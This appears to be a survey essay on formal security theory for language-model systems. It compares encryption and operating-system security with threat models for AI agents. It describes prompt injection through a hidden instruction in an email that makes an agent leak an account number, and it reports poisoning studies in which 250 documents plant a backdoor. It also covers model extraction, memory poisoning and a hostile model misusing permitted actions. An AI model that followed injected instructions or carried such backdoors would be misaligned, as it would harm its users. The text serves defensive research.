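# Theoretical Foundations of Security for AI Systems

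## What a theory of security consists of

Computer security is the study of how to keep a system working as its owners intend while somebody is trying to make it do otherwise. For some kinds of system, the field has a theory, which consists of exact definitions of "secure" and proofs that particular designs meet them. Encryption has had such definitions since the 1980s. Systems built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, mostly have no such theory. In 2026 the organisers of *Foundations of Language Model Security*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, wrote that the field "still lacks shared formal definitions of what LLM security means". For comparison, they pointed to differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

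*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) mentions two published systems, Progent and Conseca, that both restrict what an AI assistant may do. Each seems sensible, but they are difficult to compare without a common definition of what they should achieve.

### Attacker, breach, guarantee, assumption

A theory of security has four parts. The first is a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. The second is a definition of a breach, so that people can agree on whether one has happened. The third is a guarantee, which is a proved statement that no attacker within the threat model can cause that breach. The fourth is the set of security assumptions that every such proof depends on, for instance that a certain mathematical problem is hard or that the attacker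 cannot alter a certain chip.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sorts breaches into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. Security specialists now call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. "Unauthorised" here means contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, and the intruder may well be a legitimate user of the same computer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) keeps all three goals for language models and adds five more: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, and what it calls agency control, meaning that the model cannot exceed the user's intent or its own permissions. Such a list helps a designer think of what might go wrong, but it does not determine whether a given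 output is a breach, which a proof requires.

Why insist on proof at all? Saltzer and Schroeder's answer was that security is a negative requirement. The designer has to show that something never happens, under any threat, including threats that nobody has listed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had made a related point about "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system in order to test it. If a team gets in, the owners learn of a flaw. If it fails, they learn only that the state of the system's security is unknown. (No tiger team known to Anderson's panel had failed.)

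### The four parts in encryption

In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key for decrypting. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, argued that a secure scheme must do more than prevent an eavesdropper from recovering the message. An eavesdropper who cannot recover a whole message may still learn part of it, and in a card game played over the telephone, learning the suit of one card is enough to spoil the game. Also, if a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, an eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted message.

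Goldwasser and Micali assume an attacker who taps the line but does not interfere with it. The attacker knows the encryption algorithm, the possible messages and how likely each one is, and sees the ciphertext, which is the encrypted message. The attacker's computing resources may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the key. A breach is learning anything about the message. Goldwasser and Micali define "anything" by comparing two guessing games. In the first, a message m is picked at random, and the attacker guesses f(m), some fact about m such as its first letter, without seeing any ciphertext. The best strategy is always to guess the most likely value, and its success rate is the baseline. In the second, the attacker chooses f and sees an encryption of m before guessing. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient attacker can beat the baseline by a noticeable amount.

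Cryptographers usually work with a different game, which is easier to handle in proofs. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, gives it in this form:

1. A referee, the challenger, generates a public key and a secret key and hands the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger encrypts one of them, m_b, where b is 0 or 1, and hands over the ciphertext.
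4. The attacker outputs a bit b′ as a guess at b.

The attacker's advantage is

Adv = | Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 0] − Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 1] |

An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin outputs 1 half the time in either case and so has advantage 0, while one who always reads the message has advantage 1. If the challenger chooses b by a fair coin toss, the advantage is twice the distance between the attacker's rate of correct guesses and one half, so an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key) as that parameter grows.

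Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme which passes a test of this second kind is also semantically secure. An MIT thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), later showed that their two definitions and a third, by Yao, are essentially equivalent. The three definitions have very different starting points, so their agreement is some reason to think that they capture the right notion.

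A proof of security has to cover every efficient attacker, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers do this by reduction, showing how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem widely believed to be hard. Goldwasser and Micali use the problem of recognizing quadratic residues modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes. A number is a quadratic residue modulo n if it is the remainder when some square is divided by n. Anyone who knows the two primes can quickly tell residues from non-residues, but for a large class of numbers nobody knows an efficient way to do so without them. The receiver publishes n together with one non-residue y from that class. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x and transmits x² mod n; to send a 1, the sender transmits y·x² mod n. If n = 15 and y = 2, for example, a 0 becomes 1 or 4, and a 1 becomes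 2 or 8. Because each bit has several encodings, an attacker who guesses that the message is "yes" can no longer check by encrypting "yes" and comparing the results.

Suppose that some attacker can nevertheless tell the encryptions of two ℓ-bit messages apart with advantage ε. Changing one message into the other a bit at a time takes at most ℓ steps, so the attacker's behaviour must shift by at least ε/ℓ at some step, and one can find that step by running the attacker on many samples. To test whether a number is a residue, one puts it in place of the encryption of the bit that changes at that step, encrypts the remaining bits in the ordinary way, and gives the result to the attacker. The attacker's answer indicates whether the number is a residue, and it is right more often than a coin toss by about ε/5ℓ. If ε is not negligible, an efficient attack on the encryption would therefore give an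 efficient method of recognising residues.

This leaves the assumption that no such method exists. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that complexity theory could not prove that any problem of the relevant kind is hard, so in their paper "hard" means equivalent to a problem in number theory that mathematicians had failed to solve.

The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the threat model. Wu's notes include a stronger game, in which the attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one under challenge. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is not secure in this game, because multiplying an encrypted bit by a fresh square gives a different ciphertext for the same bit, which the attacker may submit for decryption. Their theorem still holds, since it covers only eavesdroppers. Step 2 of the definition requires the two messages to have equal length, so a secure scheme may still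 reveal how long a message is.

A cipher must also be useful as well as secure. One that sent the same string for every message would give an adversary advantage 0, but it would be useless. Wu therefore lists a correctness condition beside the security game, which requires that decrypting an encrypted message return the original message.

### The four parts in operating systems

Designers of operating systems had arrived at a similar structure some years earlier. Anderson's study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed the attacker was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. He defined a breach using a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, program or device, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell. Any access the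 table does not permit is a breach. Such a table is one form of security policy, the rules for which actions and flows of information the system allows.

Anderson proposed enforcing the policy with a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every requested action against the policy before it takes effect. The monitor has to meet three conditions: attackers cannot tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor in those moments either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely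 and testers had broken into it more than once.

The guarantee in this scheme has two stages: a proof that the abstract model is secure and a demonstration that the working system corresponds to the model. Anderson also listed the assumptions: the system identifies its users correctly, guards and locks protect the machine, the communication lines are safe, and the hardware works.

A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure. MITRE, a research organisation working for the US Department of Defense, gave an early, narrower definition of the TCB as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. A smaller TCB is better because somebody has to check all of it.

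Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles recur often in later work. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. They noted that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request.

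Modern processors also enforce a rule, written W⊕X, that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both at once. The attacker can put data of their choosing into a program's memory, for example by sending it an oversized input. A breach occurs if the processor runs this data as instructions. The rule prevents this as long as the hardware works and the attacker cannot change how the system has marked the memory. The guarantee is narrow, since an attacker may still misuse code that was already there, but it holds for every input, and nobody has to judge whether the input looks suspicious.

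### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, then on labelled examples, and then on outputs that people or other programs have ranked. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. It typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the software has fetched, all joined into one sequence of tokens.

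A tool call is a piece of the model's output, in an agreed format, that the surrounding software recognises and carries out, such as a request to search a mailbox or open a web page. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly, with each result added to its context window. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. No programmer wrote a program for that task, so there is no fixed code to inspect beforehand and no developer to declare which permissions the task needs.

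In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce output that its developers used training or filters to block. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection, but terminology varies, and Villa and colleagues also count users among the possible sources of injections.

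In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, and data poisoning is one way to plant it. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy of it or recover some of its internal parameters.

Villa and colleagues classify poisoning and backdoors as persistent because they change the model itself, and prompt injection as transient because it ends with the session. "Transient" fits a plain chatbot better than an agent that keeps notes between sessions. One of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues review used ChatGPT's long-term memory.

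### An assistant with a secret

An agent that manages a person's email might be able to read and send messages, and its context window might contain the person's bank account number from a form it filled in an hour earlier. The person asks for a summary of a new email. An attacker wrote that email and hid a sentence in it telling the agent to send the account number to an outside address. The software fetches the email and adds its text to the context window, and the model computes its next tokens from the whole sequence. If those tokens form a tool call that sends the account number to the outside address, the software executes it.

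In this threat model, the attacker wants the number and can send email, but cannot see the context window or alter the model. The breach is hard to define because the assistant has permission to read the number and permission to send mail. If the user had asked it to send the number to an accountant, a call to the same tool with the same contents would have been correct. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the security of agents contextual because whether an action is a violation depends on whose instruction led to it and what purpose it serves.

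The older principles still help, up to a point. A reference monitor can check each tool call, but the call comes from the model whether the user or the email prompted it, so the monitor lacks the source of the request, which complete mediation depends on. Least privilege would block this route of attack by removing the sending tool while the assistant writes a summary, provided that someone or something can work out the right permissions from each request in ordinary language. W⊕X has no ready counterpart because the email and the user's request are both in the context window as tokens of the same kind.

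Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in emails, which makes the model itself part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to memory protection built on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can search for those requests because sending another email takes little effort. A guarantee like Goldwasser and Micali's would have to cover every email that an attacker within the threat model could write. An assistant that refused to open any email would meet that standard, so Villa and colleagues pair their security game with a second game that tests what they call completeness, which is whether the system does its job when nobody is attacking it.

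## Which attackers a theory must cover

In the example of the email assistant, the attacker was an outsider who could send messages. Other possible attackers include whoever wrote the assistant's training data, the company that runs the model, other customers on the same hardware, and any agents the assistant deals with. If the threat model leaves them out, a system may be correctly proven secure under that model and still be easy for them to attack.

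### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) explains that research on machine-learning security usually describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. A proof has to hold whatever strategy the attacker picks, so its threat model leaves the strategy open and limits the attacker's budget instead. The goal is the breach the attacker wants to cause. Knowledge is what the attacker already knows about the training data, the model and the software around it. A "white-box" attacker knows all of this, and a "black-box" attacker knows none of it. Access means the points where the attacker can read or write. The budget may be computing time, queries, documents or money.

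Goldwasser and Micali's description of an eavesdropper fills in all four entries. The earlier threat model for the email assistant doesn't specify the attacker's budget, which is hard to state. Emails take almost no effort to write, so the limit may be how many arrive before somebody notices.

According to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models sold as online services, different lines of research fill in these entries in incompatible ways. Researchers who study encrypted computation distrust the company that runs the model. Those who study jailbreaks trust the company and distrust the user, while those who study prompt injection trust the user and distrust third parties. Combining their defences therefore does not protect the whole system. Zhou and colleagues describe an application that reaches a model through a reseller. A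 web page can inject instructions, another customer can infer the developer's standing instructions from response times, and the reseller can substitute a cheaper model. A defence against any one of these attacks does not stop the others.

### Attackers who write the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. The standard formal model gives the attacker a share ε of the data, so that training draws on the mixture

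P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of clean text and Q is the attacker's. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if the loss functions are smooth enough around a well-behaved optimum, the extra error on clean text generally grows as ε². A tenth of the poison then does a hundredth of the damage. Their own training runs gave fractional exponents instead, which they trace to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Either way, the theory concerns average quality on clean text. A backdoor can leave that average almost unchanged, so a bound on it gives no protection against one.

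In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the poisoned share of the training data is the right measure. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving most of the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

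Earlier studies gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for their smallest model and 155,000 for their largest, so poisoning would become less practical as models grow. Souly and colleagues found that the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents as models grow, while the number of places to publish them increases. Their largest models are also counterexamples to any claim that ordinary pretraining withstands a fixed share of poisoned data above 0.00016%.

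The number of poisoned documents may not be the right attacker budget either. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each training batch, the model had to see more of them before it learned the backdoor, perhaps because learning it depends on the number of successive updates on poisoned data. Anthropic points out in its own account of the study that attackers' main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because they move second and can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to the poison. A security game for poisoning should include this inspection.

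Souly and colleagues used a simple backdoor and did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models into agents that run commands. In the most successful setting, the 4-billion-parameter agent took the attacker's chosen action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With another kind of trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

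Hu and colleagues state their budget as a percentage, and their main experiments used 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens. Some attacks still succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

Attackers can also target fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues varied the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. In the same work, harmless fine-tuning data also weakened a model's safety, so a formal model of this stage would have to cover damage that no attacker intended.

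### Attackers who copy a model through its answers

The owner of a deployed model typically keeps its weights (the numbers set during training) secret and sells its answers. Every answer depends on the weights and reveals something about them, so they cannot be secret in the sense used in encryption, where the attacker learns nothing.

Requiring only that the exact weights stay secret is a weak requirement, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and a copy that behaves identically is just as useful to an attacker. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only which label a classifier chooses. This attacker can never determine the classifier's exact internal scores, since multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no label, but doesn't need them for a copy that chooses the same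 labels.

A stronger requirement is that nobody can build a functionally equivalent copy, meaning one that gives the same raw output on every input. Researchers have built such copies of some small networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) cites a 2023 result for networks with one hidden layer, in which the attacker does not need to know the architecture.

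Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, allow the attacker's copy of a language model to have a small error. They treat a model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens from a vocabulary of O tokens. The attacker chooses the beginning of a sequence, h, and receives a continuation f drawn at random with probability Pr[f | h]. For each length of h, these probabilities form a table with a column for every beginning, a row for every continuation, and Pr[f | h] in each cell. The model has rank S if every such table has rank at most S. Roughly, S numbers are then enough to record everything about a beginning that affects what comes next.

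Liu and Moitra prove that an attacker can copy any such model with a query count and running time polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy assigns every set of sequences a probability within η of the original's. The proof works because about S well-chosen beginnings determine all the other columns. But the bound grows with S, so the result is of little use to an attacker if a commercial model has a very high rank.

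The owner could instead watch for suspicious queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops customers who are trying to copy the model. The paper proves that, for models that small decision trees can compute, no efficient defence can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness, assuming that certain noisy equations are hard to solve. This assumption is standard in cryptography. Hardness assumptions usually protect the defender, but this one helps the attacker because it implies that the defence cannot tell the attacker's queries from honest ones.

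Positive results exist for narrower services. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes queries that let an auditor check a model for bias while revealing so little that, under standard assumptions, recovering the model is computationally hard. A general-purpose assistant cannot restrict its answers that far. *Model Privacy* (2025) formalizes this trade-off between usefulness and secrecy. For a useful model, the strongest guarantee one can realistically hope to prove is a minimum number of queries needed to make a copy of a given quality.

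Evidence on how hard it is to copy a model is mixed. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers recovered one layer of some OpenAI production models for less than $20, after which providers restricted the features that made this possible. They also cite a study in which models trained on another model's answers picked up its style but little of its knowledge or ability. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. If the accusation is right, three competitors thought imitation was worth considerable effort. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so a threat model that limited only the queries from each account would underestimate such an attacker.

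### Attackers inside the service

Customers of an AI service can sometimes learn about each other's requests by timing its responses. The service may store the results of processing one prompt and reuse them when another begins the same way, which makes the second response faster. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of 17 providers in late 2024 that found seven sharing such stored results between users. The threat model is clear enough, and keeping each customer's stored results separate closes this channel, though it slows some responses.

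The provider can be an attacker too. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two conditions on every request x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S(x) is the distribution of outputs from the service, M\*(x) is the distribution from the model the customer paid for, and D is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The second condition requires the bill c to equal the published price π of the tokens τ(x) actually used. Cryptographic methods can prove that a provider computed an answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues report proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters that take under 15 minutes each. But the provider has to cooperate, and a dishonest one has little reason to. A dishonest provider is comparatively easy to model as an attacker, because one can define the breach without interpreting the text.

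### Modelled attackers and real ones

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% concerned computer vision. Real attackers mostly guessed or used simple tricks. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that criminals spend less on computing a deceptive input than on engineering tools that produce varied attacks without an obvious signature. Apruzzese and colleagues also objected that most threat models cover only the machine learning model, which is one component of a larger system.

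By 2026, research on attacks had moved closer to practice. Of the 25 classes of attack that Zhou and colleagues list, 22 include at least one study on a commercial service. Researchers test defences on such services less than half as often as they test attacks. Whether the model behaves as intended is the subject of 44.2% of the studies, while service integrity, availability and accountability together account for 13.3%.

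Worst-case threat models are still useful when real attacks are simple. A threat model that allows any strategy includes guessing, so a proof would cover attackers who guess as well as more sophisticated ones. A threat model is inadequate when it assumes the wrong kind of access, for example by allowing only small changes to a given input when real users write entirely new prompts.

### Attackers bounded by intelligence

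Cryptography limits attackers by running time. Any particular language model, weak or strong, runs within a polynomial limit, so the limit does not separate clumsy attackers from skilful ones. The email assistant also has no key that its owner could lengthen to make attacks harder.

In *Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan for a research programme, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) suggests studying attackers with other limits: how far ahead they can plan, how many samples they can draw, how accurately they can model the world, or how large a model they use. ARIA does not yet define these limits. It argues that "AI security stands where pre-cryptographic security once was" and lacks definitions even of intelligence.

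A sampling budget, the number of attempts an attacker gets, is the easiest limit to define precisely. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A guarantee would state the largest number of attempts it covers.

Planning depth is harder to use as a bound on attackers. A reduction wraps the attacker in a larger program, and the proof works because the combined program still runs in polynomial time. But a program that calls a shallow planner many times might plan more deeply than the planner can alone, and so exceed the bound. Any guarantee based on such a bound would also no longer hold once attackers could rent a better model.

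### Memory, other agents and the model itself

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by their access at the moment of attack. External attackers can write web pages, documents or tool descriptions. User-level attackers can write into the user's prompt, and internal attackers can alter the model or its memory. Kim and colleagues put memory poisoning in the internal group, which they consider the most powerful but the least practical.

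Long-term memory makes these groups harder to separate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. The attacker who wrote the document has only external access. The survey also cites an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%.

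A formal model would have to follow the memory over time. Let x_t be everything the agent reads in session t, and m_t its memory afterwards, so that

m_t = U(m_{t−1}, x_t)

where U is the agent's rule for updating its memory. An attacker who controls only x₁ can influence m₁ and, through it, every later memory. The breach might come in session 50, when everything the agent reads is honest. A game that begins with an empty memory and ends after one answer cannot represent this attack. A longer game would have to specify how many sessions the attacker can write to, how long the game lasts, and whether the owner may inspect or erase the memory along the way.

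Cryptographic protocols for several parties state in advance which of them the attacker may control. But when agents take instructions from one another, a single message may make an honest agent work for the attacker. Chu warns that one compromised agent could take over a whole network this way. Which agents are corrupted then depends on how the honest ones respond to text, and nobody can yet predict that with a proof.

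Researchers have paid these slower attacks little attention. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and the time the attack takes. Only 6.3% of the classifications were for slow attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers or their governance. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that unfold across sessions or lie hidden in a model's weights. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact share is uncertain, but it stayed below 9% when Chu varied the classifications.

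Finally, a model may do harm that no outsider planned. A theory can assume the worst and let the attacker choose all of the model's outputs. A reference monitor's guarantee holds under that assumption if the monitor does not rely on the model. But a hostile model could still misuse actions that the monitor permits, such as sending mail. A less pessimistic threat model would assume that the model usually does what its user wants but occasionally does not. A definition based on this would have to specify how often the model may fail and in which situations.

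| Attacker | Existing formal model | Existing guarantee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of pretraining data | A share ε of the data | Halder and colleagues' law for average error, under smoothness assumptions | Backdoors; budgets counted in documents |
| Customer who fine-tunes | No standard model | None established | Which behaviour must survive fine-tuning |
| Customer who copies the model | Conditional queries; functional equivalence | Hardness results for narrow services | Minimum price of copying a general-purpose model |
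| Customer who observes timing | An observer of response times | Separate storage closes the channel | Cost in speed; other channels |
| Provider or reseller | Service integrity, as Zhou and colleagues define it | Cryptographic proofs of correct computation | Cost; the provider's cooperation |
| User who seeks forbidden output | Small changes to a given input | Certified robustness within a set distance | Entirely new prompts |
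| Author of a document or tool description | Security games such as Villa and colleagues' | Limits on actions in some agent designs | An agreed definition of a breach |
| Attacker bounded by intelligence | Candidate bounds from ARIA | None | Definitions that work with reductions |
| Writer to long-term memory | No standard model | None established | A game that spans many sessions |
| Compromised agent | Protocols with a fixed set of corrupted parties | Covers that fixed set only | Corruption that spreads through messages |
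| The model itself | Arbitrary outputs | A reference monitor's limits on actions | Harmful use of permitted actions |

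## What counts as a breach when tasks are given in natural language

Proving that a breach cannot happen requires an exact definition of the breach. This is easy for W⊕X because the hardware can check how memory is marked. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), such guarantees depend on a policy that is written in a formal language with a precise meaning and usually covers a fixed list of actions, such as the requests a program can make to its operating system.

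An agent that browses the web and runs commands meets neither condition. It can visit any address and combine its tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Its instructions are in ordinary language, and the meaning of "sensitive" in a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" changes with the circumstances. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries. Somebody could use the schedule to work out when the home is empty, but a fixed list of sensitive data would probably omit delivery times because they look harmless.

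Researchers who test agents also often don't define what counts as a breach. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents. They found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety rules, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". To pass one task in one of these benchmarks, an agent must refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing in light of "recent discussions". To pass another task in the same benchmark, it must answer a nearly identical question. Hong and colleagues could not find a rule that fits both.

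### A policy for each task

Christodorescu and colleagues work through a small example on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems as numbered "issues". A user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The least-privilege policy for this task has three parts:

1. The agent can open the page for issue 745.
2. It can write in the comment box there.
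3. It has no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

Nobody can write this policy until the user has typed the request, and the user may know nothing about security. The policy also allows more than the user asked for. The user wanted a comment saying the work is finished, but the policy allows any text in the comment box. A stricter policy would have to define which sentences mean "we're done".

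Next, the user asks the agent to summarise issue 745. Under least privilege, the agent should keep its permission to read the page and lose its permission to comment. It is hard for software to work this out safely because the context window now contains text from the issue page, some of which strangers may have written. If a model reads all of this text while predicting the new policy, an attacker's comment could cause the model to grant more access. Clearing the context window first is safe, but it erases the agent's record of its earlier work. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this problem open, but suggest policy languages that would let software calculate how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges.

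*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a partial solution called Conseca. A separate language model writes a policy for each task. It receives the user's request and any information the developer trusts, such as the names of users and files, but not the contents of emails. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy, so a malicious email cannot change the policy.

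In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The generated policy forbids deleting email and allows sending only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. The model also writes a reason for each rule, in this case that the recipient must be on the list of users from work. The rule is looser than that reason, because it accepts any address containing "@work.com", whether or not it is on the list. It is also too strict for the task, because it would block a reply to an urgent email whose subject line lacked the word "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that rules and reasons match.

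In tests, the agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Even with a better model, Conseca could not reliably set the right permissions for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because they depend on an email that the policy writer is not allowed to read.

### Instructions that an agent should follow

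The manager's email also shows that agents sometimes need to follow instructions in the data they read. For example, they have to learn from a tool's documentation how to use the tool. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another, and a good summary would then cover both, although the policy for issue 745 alone forbids opening the second page. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from a prompt injection by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Refusing every instruction in the data would not make an agent secure, because it must still use the facts it reads, and false facts can lead it to call the right tool with the wrong arguments.

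Dynamic code loading poses a similar problem for web browsers. A web page can fetch scripts, which are small programs, from other sites while the user is reading it. The page's owner can list the sites scripts may come from, and the browser can check that a script has not changed since the developer approved it. The owner can also put outside content in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. Browsers apply these controls without trying to judge whether a script is well meant.

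Agents lack both protections that make this work on the web: reliable information about the source of an instruction, and a sandbox that limits what the instruction can affect. A web page also has an owner who chooses which scripts to include, whereas people often give an agent a vague task and expect it to find the missing instructions itself.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests limiting the authority of newly found instructions, as browsers do with new scripts. For the GitLab task, such a limit might let the text of issue 745 give the agent more pages to read but never permission to write.

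### Translating sentences into formal policies

The same paper proposes software that translates requests and other natural-language rules into formal policies for a reference monitor to enforce. Several existing systems can reliably enforce a formal policy, but the translation usually comes from a single language-model call that nothing validates.

The paper's criterion for a correct translation is mutual entailment. Let N be the natural-language source and P the formal policy. For every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

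P permits a in s ⇔ N authorises a in s.

If P permits something that N does not authorise, the monitor will allow a breach. If N authorises something that P forbids, the agent cannot do part of its job. Nobody can check this criterion directly, because N is ambiguous and any automatic method of interpreting it will sometimes be wrong. That leaves three open problems.

**Grounding** means defining the terms a policy uses. Before a policy can refer to sensitive files or trusted sites, somebody has to define which files and sites those are. The definitions must also cover everything the agent can do.

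**Checkability** is the problem of reliably comparing N with P even when the vocabulary is fixed. *RAISE* (2026) gives an example in Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The requirement limits when managers can issue payments and includes an exception concerning the corporate network. A natural-looking translation makes the exception a separate rule. This is valid Cedar, but it lets managers on that network issue payments outside business hours, which the requirement forbids. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a benchmark on which over 96% of models' translations into a planning language had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but the benchmark could measure meaning only because it came with correct answers. Checking a translation in a new domain requires a correct formal description of that domain, which the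 translation was supposed to provide.

**Synthesis** means building a translator that has a proved limit on how far P can differ from N and can update P as the task changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists partial approaches, such as asking the user to approve a readable version of the policy or preparing templates for common tasks. None yet comes with a guarantee, and frequent approvals burden the user.

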